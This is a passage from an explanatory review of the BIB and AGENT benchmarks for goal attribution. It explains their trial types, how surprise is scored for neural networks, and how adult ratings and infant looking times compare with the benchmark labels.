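After eight choices of the same object, the probability is 9/10 for the familiar agent. For a new agent, both *n* and *N* are zero, so the probability is 1/2. The table also gives the surprise for each outcome, measured as −log P.

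| Outcome | Gandhi and colleagues' label | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to its preferred object | Expected | 90% | 0.11 |
| New agent goes to that object | No expectation | 50% | 0.69 |
| New agent goes to the other object | No expectation | 50% | 0.69 |
| Familiar agent goes to the other object | Unexpected | 10% | 2.30 |

Testing directly whether an observer has no expectation would be awkward, because no natural level of surprise corresponds to having none. BIB instead compares pairs of outcomes that end at the same object and differ only in the agent. A new agent should surprise the observer more than the familiar agent does by going to the familiar agent's preferred object, and less by going to the other one.

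An observer can therefore pass even if it has some expectation about what the new agent will choose. For example, an observer that assumes agents tend to have similar preferences might give the new agent a 70% chance of choosing the same object. Its surprise would then be 0.36 if the new agent chose that object and 1.20 if it chose the other, and both pairs would still be in the right order. Allowing such expectations is sensible because, as Stojnić and colleagues note, studies disagree on whether infants expect different people to share goals.

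An observer that ignores who is acting will be equally surprised by both outcomes in a pair and score at chance. An observer that is surprised by any unfamiliar shape is more troublesome. It will be right when the agents go to the preferred object, because the new agent is supposed to be the more surprising one there, and wrong when they go to the other object. Its overall score will be about 50% if the two kinds of pair are equally common, but its score on either kind alone would be misleading. Gandhi and colleagues reduce this risk for models by providing 4,000 background episodes in which a new agent takes over partway through.

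Infants have no such training. Stojnić and colleagues showed them only the pair in which both agents go to the nonpreferred object, so the new agent appeared in just one of the two test trials. An infant might look longer at that trial because the agent is new, which would work against the predicted result. Buresh and Woodward's earlier study, which inspired the task, avoided this problem by showing the new actor in both outcomes.

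### AGENT's format and the Goal Preferences scenario

AGENT contains 8,400 three-dimensional animations, each 5.6 to 25.2 seconds long. Shu and colleagues combined them into 3,360 trials, each with one to four familiarization videos followed by a test video. They set aside 1,920 trials for training and 480 for validation, all with expected outcomes. The remaining 960 are for testing and form 480 pairs. The two trials in a pair have the same familiarization, but one has an expected outcome and the other an unexpected one.

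The agent is a sphere, cone or cube. For each trial, a program randomly chooses the obstacles, objects and surroundings within the limits of the trial type, and also picks which object the agent prefers. The agent then follows a path assembled from handwritten waypoints and actions, such as walking to a wall and jumping over it. It turns to look around before it sets off, a cue to animacy that BIB's shapes don't have.

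In the Goal Preferences scenario, the agent stands between two objects that differ in shape and colour. In the only familiarization video, it goes to its preferred object. At test, it goes to that object again (expected) or to the other one (unexpected). By the formula above, a single choice raises the probability of the same choice next time to only 67%, compared with 90% after the eight choices in BIB. An observer therefore needs to assume fairly stable preferences to be confident.

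In AGENT, the objects change places in only half of the test videos. An observer that expects the agent to return to the same side will be wrong in that half and right in the other, so it will score about 50% overall, the same as an observer that is guessing. Telling the two apart requires scoring the trials with and without a swap separately. In BIB's Preference Task, an observer that makes the same mistake scores close to zero.

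AGENT adds control over effort. Shu and colleagues place obstacles between the agent and the objects to vary how hard each object is to reach. They combine two familiarization set-ups with two test set-ups to get four types of trial.

| Type | Effort during familiarization | Effort at test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Equal for both objects | Equal for both objects |
| 1.2 | Equal for both objects | Greater for the nonpreferred object |
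| 1.3 | Greater for the preferred object | Equal for both objects |
| 1.4 | Greater for the preferred object | Greater for the nonpreferred object |

Type 1.1 is the closest to Woodward's experiment. Both objects take the same effort to reach, so the agent's choice can only reflect which one it prefers.

The other types are easier to understand with some numbers. Let *R*ₚ be the reward for the preferred object and *R*ₙ the reward for the other one, and suppose that a low obstacle costs 1 and a high one costs 3. In the familiarization video for Types 1.3 and 1.4, the agent crosses the high obstacle although it could have reached the other object over the low one. If it maximizes reward minus cost, then

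*R*ₚ − 3 > *R*ₙ − 1, so *R*ₚ > *R*ₙ + 2

This is stronger evidence than in Types 1.1 and 1.2, where the choice shows only that *R*ₚ is larger than *R*ₙ. The familiarization video also rules out that the agent just takes the easiest route, since that route would have led to the other object.

At test, Types 1.1 and 1.3 require the observer to know which object the agent prefers, because the effort is equal. In Types 1.2 and 1.4, the high obstacle stands in front of the nonpreferred object, and the agent should choose the preferred one as long as

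*R*ₚ − 1 > *R*ₙ − 3, so *R*ₚ > *R*ₙ − 2

This would be true even if the agent liked both objects equally. An observer could also get these two types right by expecting the agent to take the easier route, so they are less demanding tests of preference.

### Preferences inferred from effort

The Cost-Reward Trade-offs scenario follows the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The agent does not choose between the objects during familiarization, because each of the four videos contains only one of them.

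| Object | Easy obstacle | Medium obstacle | Hard obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| More preferred | Not shown | Crosses | Gives up |
| Less preferred | Crosses | Gives up | Not shown |

As in the infant experiment, counting the agent's visits doesn't show which object it values more, but the medium obstacle does. The agent crosses that obstacle for one object, so it can't have given up on the other because it was unable to cross.

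The videos in which the agent gives up are essential because they set upper limits on how much it values each object. Suppose that the easy, medium and hard obstacles take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross. The successful crossings show only that the more preferred object is worth at least 2 units to the agent and the less preferred one at least 1, so the less preferred one could still be worth 10. Adding the videos in which the agent gives up narrows the values to between 2 and 3 for the more preferred object and between 1 and 2 for the less preferred one.

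The two objects first appear together at test. In Type 4.1, there are no obstacles or equally difficult ones, so the agent should go to the object with the higher reward. In Type 4.2, a harder obstacle stands in front of the less preferred object. This gives the agent another reason to avoid that object, and an observer can again answer correctly by considering effort alone.

Despite the scenario's name, neither type of test involves a trade-off between the two objects. The agent never has to make a greater effort to reach the object it prefers, so an observer that has worked out the ranking can then ignore costs. A stricter test would put a medium obstacle in front of only the preferred object. With the numbers above, that object would be worth between 0 and 1 after the cost of reaching it, while the other would still be worth between 1 and 2. The agent should therefore go to the object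 it likes less, but an observer that had learned only the ranking would predict that it goes to the one it prefers. The Goal Preferences scenario has no such test either.

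## Trials that remove, move or hide obstacles

BIB and AGENT include trials that change the obstacles in a scene. These trials test whether an observer that knows which object an agent wants can also predict how the agent will get to it. Many of them derive from the jumping experiment by Gergely and colleagues, in which an agent jumps over an obstacle that is later removed, so it no longer needs to jump.

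### Familiar paths that become too long

In BIB's Efficiency Task, the agent has only one object to go to, so its goal is obvious. During familiarization, a black barrier stands in the way and the agent takes an efficient path around it. The test repeats the layout of one familiarization trial, except that the barrier is gone or in a different place. In the expected outcome, the agent takes an efficient path through the new layout.

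If the barrier has only moved, the agent's path still has to curve. These trials are useful because an observer could handle a missing barrier just by expecting agents to travel in straight lines. That rule doesn't clearly predict which path an agent will take around an obstacle.

In one of BIB's two kinds of unexpected outcome, the path control, the agent repeats its exact path from familiarization, which is now needlessly long. As with the toy swap, an observer that is surprised by unfamiliar movement, or that expects the agent to repeat itself, will get the answer wrong.

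However, a needless detour usually takes longer than a direct trip, so an observer that finds long trips surprising could be right without considering the barrier. Stojnić and colleagues also found that 11-month-olds looked longer overall during this task than during the toy swap, which they attribute to the longer test videos. In a second experiment, they matched the lengths of the two test videos that each infant saw.

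The time control deals with this problem. The agent again takes an inefficient path, but Gandhi and colleagues start the object closer to the agent in the unexpected outcome, so the trip lasts exactly as long as the efficient one.

Suppose the agent starts at (2, 5) and the object is at (8, 5), counting from the bottom left as before. A barrier fills column 5 from the bottom edge up to row 7, so the agent has to climb to row 8 and come back down. Without cutting corners, this takes four straight steps and four diagonal ones:

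4 + 4√2 ≈ 9.66

Once the barrier is gone, the agent can reach the object in six straight steps. For the time control, the object moves to (6, 5), and the agent goes up one square, right four and down one. That is also six straight steps, although four would have been enough.

| Outcome at test | Shortest route | Agent's route | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unexpected, path control | 6 | 9.66 | 3.66 |
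| Unexpected, time control | 4 | 6 | 2 |

An observer that responds to the length of the route passes the path control but can't distinguish the expected outcome from the time control. To get both right, it has to compare the agent's route with the shortest one available. In the time control, however, the two outcomes no longer start from the same scene, so an observer could react to how close the object is before the agent has moved.

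BIB's background episodes show agents navigating around barriers, but the barriers never change between familiarization and test. A model therefore has to infer that a new layout requires a new path.

### Agents that take needless detours

Some agents in the Efficiency Task are irrational from the start. During familiarization, they follow the same curved paths as the rational agents, but with no barrier in the way. At test, the observer sees an agent take an inefficient path. Gandhi and colleagues label this path unexpected if the agent was rational during familiarization, but say the observer should have no expectation if it was irrational.

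This comparison rules out the explanation that the observer expects everything that moves to be efficient, because such an observer would be equally surprised by both agents and would score at chance. An observer that remembers only the agents' movements would also score at chance, because both agents made the same movements during familiarization. To tell the agents apart, the observer must have noticed whether a barrier made those movements necessary. Gergely and colleagues used the same logic when they placed the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing.

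Zhi-Xuan and colleagues represent this difference with a number β for each agent's efficiency. The higher β is, the less likely the agent is to take an action that makes its trip longer. In the example above, the detour is 3.66 longer than the direct route. If the agent simply chooses between these two routes, their formula gives

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.66β))

The agent takes the detour only 2.5% of the time when β is 1 and half of the time when β is 0. An observer that has seen eight efficient trips should infer a high β and find a detour surprising. After eight needless detours, it should infer a β close to zero and be much less surprised by another.

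In this model β is never negative, so the observer can learn that an agent doesn't care about distance but not that it likes long routes. That fits the "no expectation" label, though the label is debatable, since eight detours in a row seem like a good reason to expect a ninth.

Psychologists also disagree about what infants expect of a previously inefficient agent. According to Stojnić and colleagues, earlier studies found that infants do not expect such an agent to become efficient when an obstacle disappears. However, Liu and Spelke found in 2017 that infants do expect it to become efficient when the test introduces a new obstacle. BIB changes both the number and the positions of the obstacles, so it could prompt either response.

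Stojnić and colleagues therefore turned these trials into a separate task for infants. The infants watch one agent move inefficiently, then at test see it move either efficiently or inefficiently. The researchers allowed in advance that infants might be surprised by continued inefficiency or might have no expectation. The version for models is less flexible, because it counts a model as wrong if it rates the irrational agent's detour as more surprising than the rational agent's.

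### A preferred object that is out of reach

The Inaccessible Goal Task combines obstacles with preferences. During familiarization, as in the Multi-Agent Task, one agent consistently chooses the same object. At test, both objects are in new places and the agent goes to the nonpreferred one.

In both outcomes, the agent goes to the object it does not prefer. In the expected outcome, black barriers enclose the preferred object, so the agent has a good reason to settle for the other one. In the unexpected outcome, the agent could have reached either object. The observer passes if it rates the unexpected outcome as more surprising.

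The agent chooses the nonpreferred object in both outcomes, so an observer that ignores barriers and always expects the agent to pursue its preferred object will be equally surprised both times. To pass, an observer must understand that a preference affects behaviour only if the agent can act on it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the preference calculation from the Multi-Agent Task, which gave 90% for the preferred object and 10% for the other, to cases where the preferred object becomes inaccessible. They remove that object from the options and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. If there were two objects, the nonpreferred one now has a probability of 100%.

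| Preferred object | Probability of going to the other object | Surprise (−log P) |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | 10% | 2.30 |
| Enclosed | 100% | 0 |

This assumes that the agent will go to one of the objects, but a real agent might also wait or give up. Gandhi and colleagues are more cautious and say that the observer should have weak or no expectation when the preferred object is enclosed. BIB scores only which outcome the observer finds more surprising, so an observer can pass under either assumption. It could even pass without learning the preference, because the agent's destination is easier to predict when it can reach only one object than when it can reach two.

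The infant evidence behind this task is less direct than for the toy swap. Gandhi and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Scott and Baillargeon showed 16-month-olds an agent facing two identical objects, one in a container with a lid and one in a container without. The infants expected the agent to reach for the object in the container without a lid. Because the objects were identical, the infants didn't have to set a preference aside, whereas BIB's observers do.

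Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants might be surprised simply because an object has become inaccessible, and so look longer at the wrong outcome. Infants might also take the rearranged barriers to mean that the agent is now in a different place, and so not expect its earlier preference to carry over.

### A key, a lock and a green barrier

An agent sometimes has to do something else before it can reach its goal. In the Instrumental Action Task, a green barrier keeps the agent away from an object. The agent collects a triangular key and inserts it into a lock, which makes the barrier disappear, and then goes to the object.

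After eight trials like this, an observer could conclude that the agent wants the object and needs the key to reach it, that the agent likes keys, or that the agent follows a fixed routine. The test has three scenarios, each with two outcomes.

| Scenario | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | Agent goes directly to the object | Agent goes to the key |
| Inconsequential barrier | Agent goes directly to the object | Agent goes to the key |
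| Blocking barrier | Agent goes to the key while the barrier blocks the object | Agent goes to the key although the barrier does not block the object |

The scenario with no barrier rules out the explanation that the observer treats the key as the goal or expects the routine to continue, because fetching the key is the familiar action but no longer achieves anything.

In the scenario with an inconsequential barrier, the green barrier is still there but doesn't block the object. An observer that has merely associated green barriers with keys will wrongly expect the agent to fetch the key, so the observer has to consider where the barrier is.

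An observer could get both of these scenarios right without understanding the key, just by expecting agents to go straight to objects. The scenario with a blocking barrier tests for this. The agent goes to the key in both outcomes, so an observer that always expects the agent to go to the object will be surprised both times. To pass, the observer has to recognize that going to the key makes sense only when the barrier blocks the object.

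These trips can be understood as another form of efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model picking up the key and using it as actions that cost one unit each, the same as a straight step. Suppose the object is five steps away. Fetching the key might take three steps, carrying it to the lock another four, and walking from there to the object five more:

3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 5 = 14

This is nine more than the direct trip, so an efficient agent would go for the key only if it had no direct route. The task therefore comes close to what Csibra asked for, an action that makes sense only as a means to something else.

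The key and lock also appear in 4,000 background episodes, but there the green barrier surrounds the agent instead of the object, and the agent uses the key to let itself out. A model that has learned what the barrier does should also be able to handle trials where it surrounds the object, but a model that has learned only how a confined agent escapes may not.

Infants face a different difficulty because BIB's key is unfamiliar and works on a barrier it doesn't touch, so they may not realize that it makes the barrier disappear. Stojnić and colleagues point out that infants in earlier studies, such as the one with the toy on a cloth, either knew what the tool did or had a chance to use it themselves. They suggest making the tool visibly change, for example in colour, when the agent touches it. Such changes have helped infants understand unfamiliar actions in other studies.

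### Visible obstacles in AGENT

AGENT's Action Efficiency scenario also starts with an agent reaching an object and then changes the obstacles. Shu and colleagues divide it into five types, numbered 2.1 to 2.5.

In the first four trial types, the agent gets past an obstacle during familiarization, and at test it no longer needs the path it took. The agent takes an efficient path in the expected outcome and repeats its old path in the unexpected one.

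Type 2.1 removes the obstacle, as in the infant experiment. Predicting that the agent will repeat its movement gives the wrong answer, but an observer that has learned "agents jump when there is a wall" can still get the trial right. This rule fails in Type 2.2, which keeps an obstacle in the scene but places it out of the agent's way. The observer has to relate the obstacle's position to the agent's route, much as with BIB's inconsequential barrier.

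Type 2.3 uses a smaller obstacle that is still in the way, so the agent has reason to make some effort, but less than before. Suppose that walking to the object takes 6 units of effort and jumping adds 2 for each unit of height. The total is then 12 with a wall 3 units high and 8 with a wall 1 unit high. At test, an agent that repeats its high jump over the low wall wastes 4 units, compared with 6 if the wall had disappeared. An observer that accepts any jump as long as there is something to jump over will miss this wasted effort.

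Type 2.4 replaces the obstacle with one of a different type, such as a wall with a door in it or a chasm with a bridge across it. The new obstacle can be just as large and in the same place, so an observer that considers only size and position would still expect a jump. The observer has to notice that the agent can now walk through the door or across the bridge.

Type 2.5 controls for a different mistake. An observer could do well on the other types by expecting agents to take the shortest line to the object, even through solid obstacles. In Type 2.5, repeating the familiar path takes the agent through a wall. For instance, if the agent walked straight to the object during familiarization, that path is still the shortest line at test but is now physically impossible. The observer should be surprised by this path even though it is short and familiar.

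Young infants already have the knowledge this requires. They expect solid objects not to pass through one another, and Gandhi and colleagues cite studies showing that infants apply the same principle to human hands. Type 2.5 tests whether an observer combines this principle with its expectation of efficiency. An observer can pass it using solidity alone, so it is more useful alongside the other types than as a test of goal attribution on its own.

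AGENT has no equivalent of BIB's time control. In Types 2.1 to 2.4, the unexpected path generally involves more movement, which could help an observer that is surprised by longer or more strenuous trips. Type 2.5 partly guards against this, because walking through a wall is usually quicker than getting past it. Gandhi and colleagues note that AGENT also has no irrational agents, so an observer can safely assume every agent is efficient.

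### Obstacles behind a screen

In all the trials so far, the observer sees the obstacles and has to predict the action. In AGENT's Unobserved Constraints scenario, which follows the hidden-obstacle experiment by Csibra and colleagues, the observer sees the action and has to infer the obstacle. The agent makes a detour to reach an object, but a screen hides the area it avoids. The screen then falls and reveals whether the detour was necessary.

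In Type 3.1, the expected outcome reveals an obstacle that justifies the detour, and the unexpected outcome reveals empty space. As in the infant experiment, the empty space is surprising only to an observer that has already inferred an obstacle.

The efficiency formula shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose the observer initially thinks an obstacle is as likely as not, and that an agent always makes the detour if there is one. An agent with a β of 1 makes a detour of the same length as before only 2.5% of the time when nothing is in the way. After seeing the detour, the probability of an obstacle is

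0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.025) ≈ 0.98

The surprise at finding an obstacle is then about 0.02, compared with 3.7 for an empty space. The inference depends on assuming the agent is efficient, because if β were 0, the same detour would raise the probability of an obstacle only to 67%.

An observer could pass Type 3.1 just by learning that screens usually have something behind them. It would then be surprised by the empty space even if the agent had gone straight to the object. Type 3.2 guards against this by making the unexpected outcome depend on whether the path was efficient, not on whether a barrier is absent. If the agent jumped high, a low wall behind the screen would not explain the jump, so the observer has to infer roughly what kind of obstacle would make the path reasonable. Type 2.3 tests a similar judgment about a high jump over a low wall, but with the wall visible.

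### What each change is meant to test

| Manipulation | Inference it is meant to require | Simpler rule it is meant to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| BIB: barrier removed or moved, old path repeated (path control) | The agent will adapt its path to the new layout | The agent repeats its movements |
| BIB: inefficient path of equal duration (time control) | The path is longer than it needs to be | Longer trips are more surprising |
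| BIB: same detour by a rational or irrational agent | Some agents are less efficient than others | Every agent takes the shortest path |
| BIB: preferred object enclosed or accessible | An agent may settle for another object if it can't reach the one it prefers | The agent always pursues its preferred object |
| BIB: no green barrier | The key was only a means to reach the object | The agent wants the key or follows a routine |
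| BIB: inconsequential green barrier | The key is useful only if the barrier blocks the object | A green barrier means the agent will fetch the key |
| BIB: green barrier blocks the object or does not | The agent has to fetch the key before it can reach the object | The agent always goes straight to the object |
| AGENT 2.1: obstacle removed | The old effort is no longer necessary | The agent repeats its movements |
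| AGENT 2.2: obstacle out of the way | An obstacle matters only if it blocks the route | The agent makes a detour whenever it sees an obstacle |
| AGENT 2.3: smaller obstacle | The effort should match the size of the obstacle | Any obstacle justifies any amount of effort |
| AGENT 2.4: different type of obstacle, such as a wall with a door | The agent can use the new opening or crossing | An obstacle of the same size requires the same action |
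| AGENT 2.5: familiar path passes through a wall | Agents cannot move through solid objects | The agent takes the shortest line to the object |
| AGENT 3.1: screen falls to reveal an obstacle or no barrier | Something hidden must have made the detour necessary | Either scene is equally plausible, because both are physically possible |
| AGENT 3.2: screen falls and the path still proves inefficient | The hidden obstacle must be of a kind that explains the path | There is always something behind a screen |

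## Measuring surprise in models, infants and adults

Every trial in BIB and AGENT tests whether an observer finds one outcome more surprising than another. Researchers can measure surprise in infants by timing how long they look at each outcome, and in adults by asking for a rating. For a model, they calculate surprise from the difference between what the model predicted and what happened.

### From predictions to surprise scores

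The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested on BIB watch each test video at three frames per second and make a new prediction at every frame. One network predicts the next frame as an image, and its error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. Others use behaviour cloning to predict the agent's next action, which is its change in position along each axis, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a predicted action (p₁, p₂) and an actual action (a₁, a₂), the error is

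e = [(p₁ − a₁)² + (p₂ − a₂)²] / 2

If the network predicts a full step up and to the left but the agent moves down and to the right, the error is 4, the highest possible.

Suppose one object is up and to the left of the agent and another is up and to the right, and the network is 70% sure that the agent will go right. Because squared error penalizes large misses heavily, the network's best prediction is a weighted compromise between the two directions:

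0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 1)

The error is then 0.18 if the agent goes right and 0.98 if it goes left. A network with no expectation would predict a step straight up, and its error would be 0.5 either way. The error can therefore show which object the network expected the agent to choose.

In AGENT, Shu and colleagues test an extended version of ToMnet and an inverse-planning model. Each model predicts the agent's whole path from the start of the test video, and its surprise is the distance between this path and the one the agent takes. The inverse-planning model predicts a path for each of many possible sets of rewards and costs, then averages the distances, weighting each by the probability of that set. To compare paths of different lengths, it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one path in time to line it up with the other.

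The network tested on BIB predicts an agent's path one step at a time, while AGENT's models predict it in advance. When an agent in BIB turns towards the wrong object, the network may make one large error and then several small ones, because it receives the agent's new position before each prediction. AGENT's models can't adjust in this way, so their error keeps growing as the agent moves away from the predicted path.

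The hidden-obstacle trials need special treatment because the agent has finished moving before the screen falls. Shu and colleagues remove the screen, fill in the hidden part of the agent's path with a smooth curve, and compare this path with the one the model predicts for the revealed scene. The score therefore measures how well the path suits the obstacle. A model can do well without predicting what was behind the screen, so these trials are more like the ones with visible obstacles than they first appear.

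### Pairwise accuracy

Pixel errors, distances and human ratings are in different units, so comparing them directly would make little sense. Shu and colleagues therefore use only their order, a method they take from an earlier benchmark on intuitive physics. For a matched set with *N*₊ unexpected and *N*₋ expected outcomes, pairwise accuracy is

accuracy = (1 / N₊N₋) · Σᵢ Σⱼ I(rᵢ⁺ > rⱼ⁻)

Here *r*ᵢ⁺ is the surprise rating of an unexpected outcome and *r*ⱼ⁻ that of an expected one. The indicator *I* is one if the unexpected outcome has the higher rating and zero otherwise. Suppose two unexpected outcomes have ratings of 70 and 40, and two expected outcomes have ratings of 55 and 20. This gives four comparisons.

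| | Expected outcome rated 55 | Expected outcome rated 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome rated 70 | Correct | Correct |
| Unexpected outcome rated 40 | Wrong | Correct |

Three of the four are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. When a model is the observer, each pair usually has one expected and one unexpected outcome, so the model is either right or wrong about it. BIB scores models the same way.

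The more pairs a test has, the less its scores vary by luck. BIB has 1,000 pairs per task, so an observer that guesses will nearly always score within about three percentage points of 50%. AGENT's 480 test pairs cover 13 trial types, or about 37 pairs per type. An observer that guesses could easily score from 34% to 66% on one type, so small differences in score between types mean little.

A relative score also doesn't measure the size of the difference in surprise. A model with errors of 0.50 for the expected outcome and 0.51 for the unexpected one gets the same credit as a model with errors of 0.10 and 0.90. A model with errors of 3.80 and 3.90 gets that credit too, even though it predicted both outcomes badly. High accuracy shows that a model's error is consistently lower for the expected outcome, but the model may still be poor at predicting what the agent will do.

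### The worst-predicted step

A BIB network makes many predictions during a test video, so Gandhi and colleagues need a way to combine the errors. They use only the largest one:

surprise = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_T)

This can make a big difference. Suppose a network makes moderate errors throughout the expected outcome but predicts the unexpected outcome well, except when the agent turns towards the wrong object.

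| Outcome | Errors over ten steps | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.10 at every step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unexpected | 0.02 at nine steps, 0.60 at one | 0.078 | 0.60 |

Averaging the error over all steps makes the expected outcome look more surprising, while using only the largest error ranks the two outcomes correctly. Using the largest error suits trials in which a single turn reveals the agent's choice, but one stray error in the expected outcome can then decide the result.

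Gandhi and colleagues scored trials by the worst step because averaging consistently gave lower accuracy. Choosing a scoring rule by its results slightly inflates the scores, but the networks fail some of the tasks even under this more favourable rule. A later model scored by averaging would be at a disadvantage compared with these networks.

Neither rule checks whether the large error comes at the right moment. An observer should be surprised when the agent heads for the wrong object, but a network's largest error might come when the agent first starts to move or passes close to a barrier. Gandhi and colleagues looked at the worst-predicted frames of some episodes, which helps explain individual mistakes but doesn't affect the score.

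Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared two ways of scoring a model's surprise at videos of possible and impossible physical events. They marked when and where each impossible event became visible. The local score was the model's average error in that part of the video, and the overall score was its average error across all its predictions. For one model, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Only the local score was right in 24 of these, and only the overall score was right in the other 19.

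These 19 pairs are more worrying because the model got credit for errors unrelated to the impossible event. However, the model was early in training and was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure, so much of the disagreement could be noise. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, though the model was still close to chance. Xu and Cai also found large differences in a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. Its accuracy on one physical principle, continuity, fell from about 80% overall to 54% when they counted only local errors.

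Their study concerns physics rather than goals, and its overall score is an average, not a maximum, but the same check would still be useful for BIB. BIB's generated scenes make it easy to find the step where the agent's path first departs from the expected one. A model that has inferred the goal should make a large error at that step.

### Adult ratings of AGENT

Shu and colleagues recruited 300 adults online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched familiarization videos, then rated a test video from 0 ("not at all surprising") to 100 ("extremely surprising"). Ten people rated each of 240 randomly chosen test trials, a quarter of the test set. Nobody saw both outcomes of the same scene, so participants couldn't spot the unexpected one by comparing the two.

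On average, the participants rated every unexpected outcome as significantly more surprising than the matching expected one. Their pooled ratings therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, which is good evidence that AGENT's labels match adult intuitions.

Shu and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of a single observer. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers put each participant's ratings on a common scale before applying the accuracy formula. The result was .91, meaning that someone who watched the unexpected outcome was more surprised than someone who watched the expected outcome about 91% of the time.

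| Scenario | Single-observer accuracy by trial type | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Preferences | 1.1: .95; 1.2: .95; 1.3: .92; 1.4: .97 | .95 |
| Action Efficiency | 2.1: .87; 2.2: .93; 2.3: .86; 2.4: .95; 2.5: .94 | .91 |
| Unobserved Constraints | 3.1: .88; 3.2: .94 | .92 |
| Cost-Reward Trade-offs | 4.1: .82; 4.2: .91 | .87 |

The lowest score is for Type 4.1, where the observer must infer from four videos which object the agent values more. Accuracy is higher in Type 4.2, where considering effort alone also gives the right answer. Type 2.3, in which the agent makes a high jump over a low wall, is also relatively difficult, perhaps because the unexpected outcome is only somewhat wasteful. Adults did better on Type 3.2 than on Type 3.1, even though Type 3.2 is meant to be the stricter test.

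The single-observer figure is useful for comparison but isn't an upper limit. It is below 100% partly because individual ratings are noisy, and averaging ten of them removes most of this noise. A model that scores .96 may be more consistent than one person rating videos online, without understanding the agents any better.

The adults could also reason deliberately about the videos, and they knew they were judging surprise. Their ratings validate AGENT's labels for adults but don't show that infants would respond to these videos the same way.

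### Testing infants on BIB

Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Caretakers placed the infant in front of a screen at home and closed their eyes during the videos to avoid influencing the infant. An experimenter, who didn't know which video was playing, recorded when the infant was looking. Each video froze once the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen for a minute or until the infant looked away for two seconds.

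Each infant saw eight familiarization trials and then both test outcomes, in an order that varied between infants. The researchers analysed looking times with a regression that accounts for some infants generally looking longer than others. Its *p*-value is the probability of a difference in looking time at least as large as the one observed if the outcome had no effect. By convention, a value below .05 counts as statistically significant.

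The first experiment included 26 infants and two tasks, with 24 sessions per task. In the Goal-Directed Task, which is BIB's Preference Task under another name, infants looked longer when the agent went to the nonpreferred object (*p* = .040). In the Efficient-Agent Task, they looked longer when the agent took a needlessly long path.

Stojnić and colleagues report F(1, 23) = 2.60 and *p* = .016 for the Efficient-Agent result, but that *F* would give *p* ≈ .12. A likely explanation is that 2.60 is a *t* value, which would give *p* = .016 and an *F* of about 6.76. The combined result for both tasks, F(1, 66) = 11.34, also fits the larger *F* better. The result is therefore probably sound, but the second experiment gives better evidence.

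That experiment had 58 infants and 288 sessions across six tasks. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their design and analysis plan before collecting data, and they stopped when 32 infants had completed every task. They excluded another 39 sessions, mostly because of technical problems or because the infant barely looked at the videos. A second person recoded 48 sessions, and the new timings matched the originals almost perfectly.

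| Task | Sessions | Outcome infants looked at longer | *F* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 48 | Agent goes to the nonpreferred object | 4.09 | .049 |
| Multi-Agent | 49 | No significant difference, but longer on average when the new agent appears | 3.41 | .071 |
| Inaccessible-Goal | 47 | No clear difference | 0.02 | .891 |
| Efficient-Agent | 47 | Efficient agent takes an inefficient path | 7.72 | .008 |
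| Inefficient-Agent | 49 | No significant difference, but longer on average when the agent is still inefficient | 2.51 | .119 |
| Instrumental-Action | 48 | No clear difference | 0.03 | .853 |

Infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of the six tasks, the same two as in the first experiment. The Goal-Directed result is barely significant, and would not be significant after correcting for six tests. It is more convincing because it replicates the first experiment's finding and agrees with Woodward's original result. Across all six tasks, infants did not look significantly longer at the unexpected outcomes (*p* = .133).

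Stojnić and colleagues reported further, unplanned analyses in an earlier version of the paper. In the Instrumental-Action Task, 21 infants had lost interest during familiarization, with their looking time falling to half its initial level. At test, these infants looked for an average of 7.14 seconds when the agent needlessly went to the key and 5.25 seconds when it went straight to the object. The other 27 infants showed the opposite pattern, averaging 8.83 and 10.00 seconds. These differences largely cancel out, which explains the lack of an overall difference.

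The first group's results fit earlier studies, which began the test only after an infant's looking time had fallen by half. Perhaps BIB's eight trials are too few for many infants to make sense of a key, a lock and a disappearing barrier. But the researchers found no such relationship in the other five tasks, so the one in this task could be a coincidence.

### Correct answers that infants did not give

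A perfect score on BIB may not mean that a model reasons like a baby. On four of the six tasks, Stojnić and colleagues did not find in infants the difference in surprise that BIB requires of a model, even though they showed the infants the clearest examples of each task.

The Multi-Agent Task shows the mismatch most clearly. A new agent going to the nonpreferred object should be less surprising than the original agent doing so, but infants, if anything, looked longer at the new agent. A model that matched their average looking times would therefore get this comparison wrong.

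BIB's comparison between rational and irrational agents, in which the rational agent's detour should be more surprising, has a similar problem. When Stojnić and colleagues compared the Efficient-Agent and Inefficient-Agent Tasks directly, they found no significant difference in how strongly infants responded to an inefficient path (*p* = .484). A model that predicted every agent would become efficient would be consistent with this result but score at chance.

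These results don't show that infants lack the expectations tested. Small studies of infants often miss real effects. A test with 48 infants has only about an even chance of detecting a typical effect on looking time, assuming each infant's two looking times are moderately correlated. Infants had also succeeded at related tasks with more familiar materials, such as the toy on a cloth.

Infants don't have an accuracy score to compare with a model's. Gandhi and colleagues point out that researchers compare a group's average looking times, which can't produce a score of 100%. Many infants look longer at the expected outcome even when the group, on average, looks longer at the unexpected one. A model that is right on 95% of BIB's pairs is therefore far more consistent than an infant, and a model that is right on 60% isn't necessarily worse than infants.

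It seems best to treat BIB's answers as the researchers' view of how a sensible observer would respond. Infants' responses to BIB's own videos support those answers for the Preference Task and the basic efficiency trials. The answers for the other tasks rest on earlier experiments with different materials and, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, partly on extensions of those experiments.

### Expectation or visual novelty

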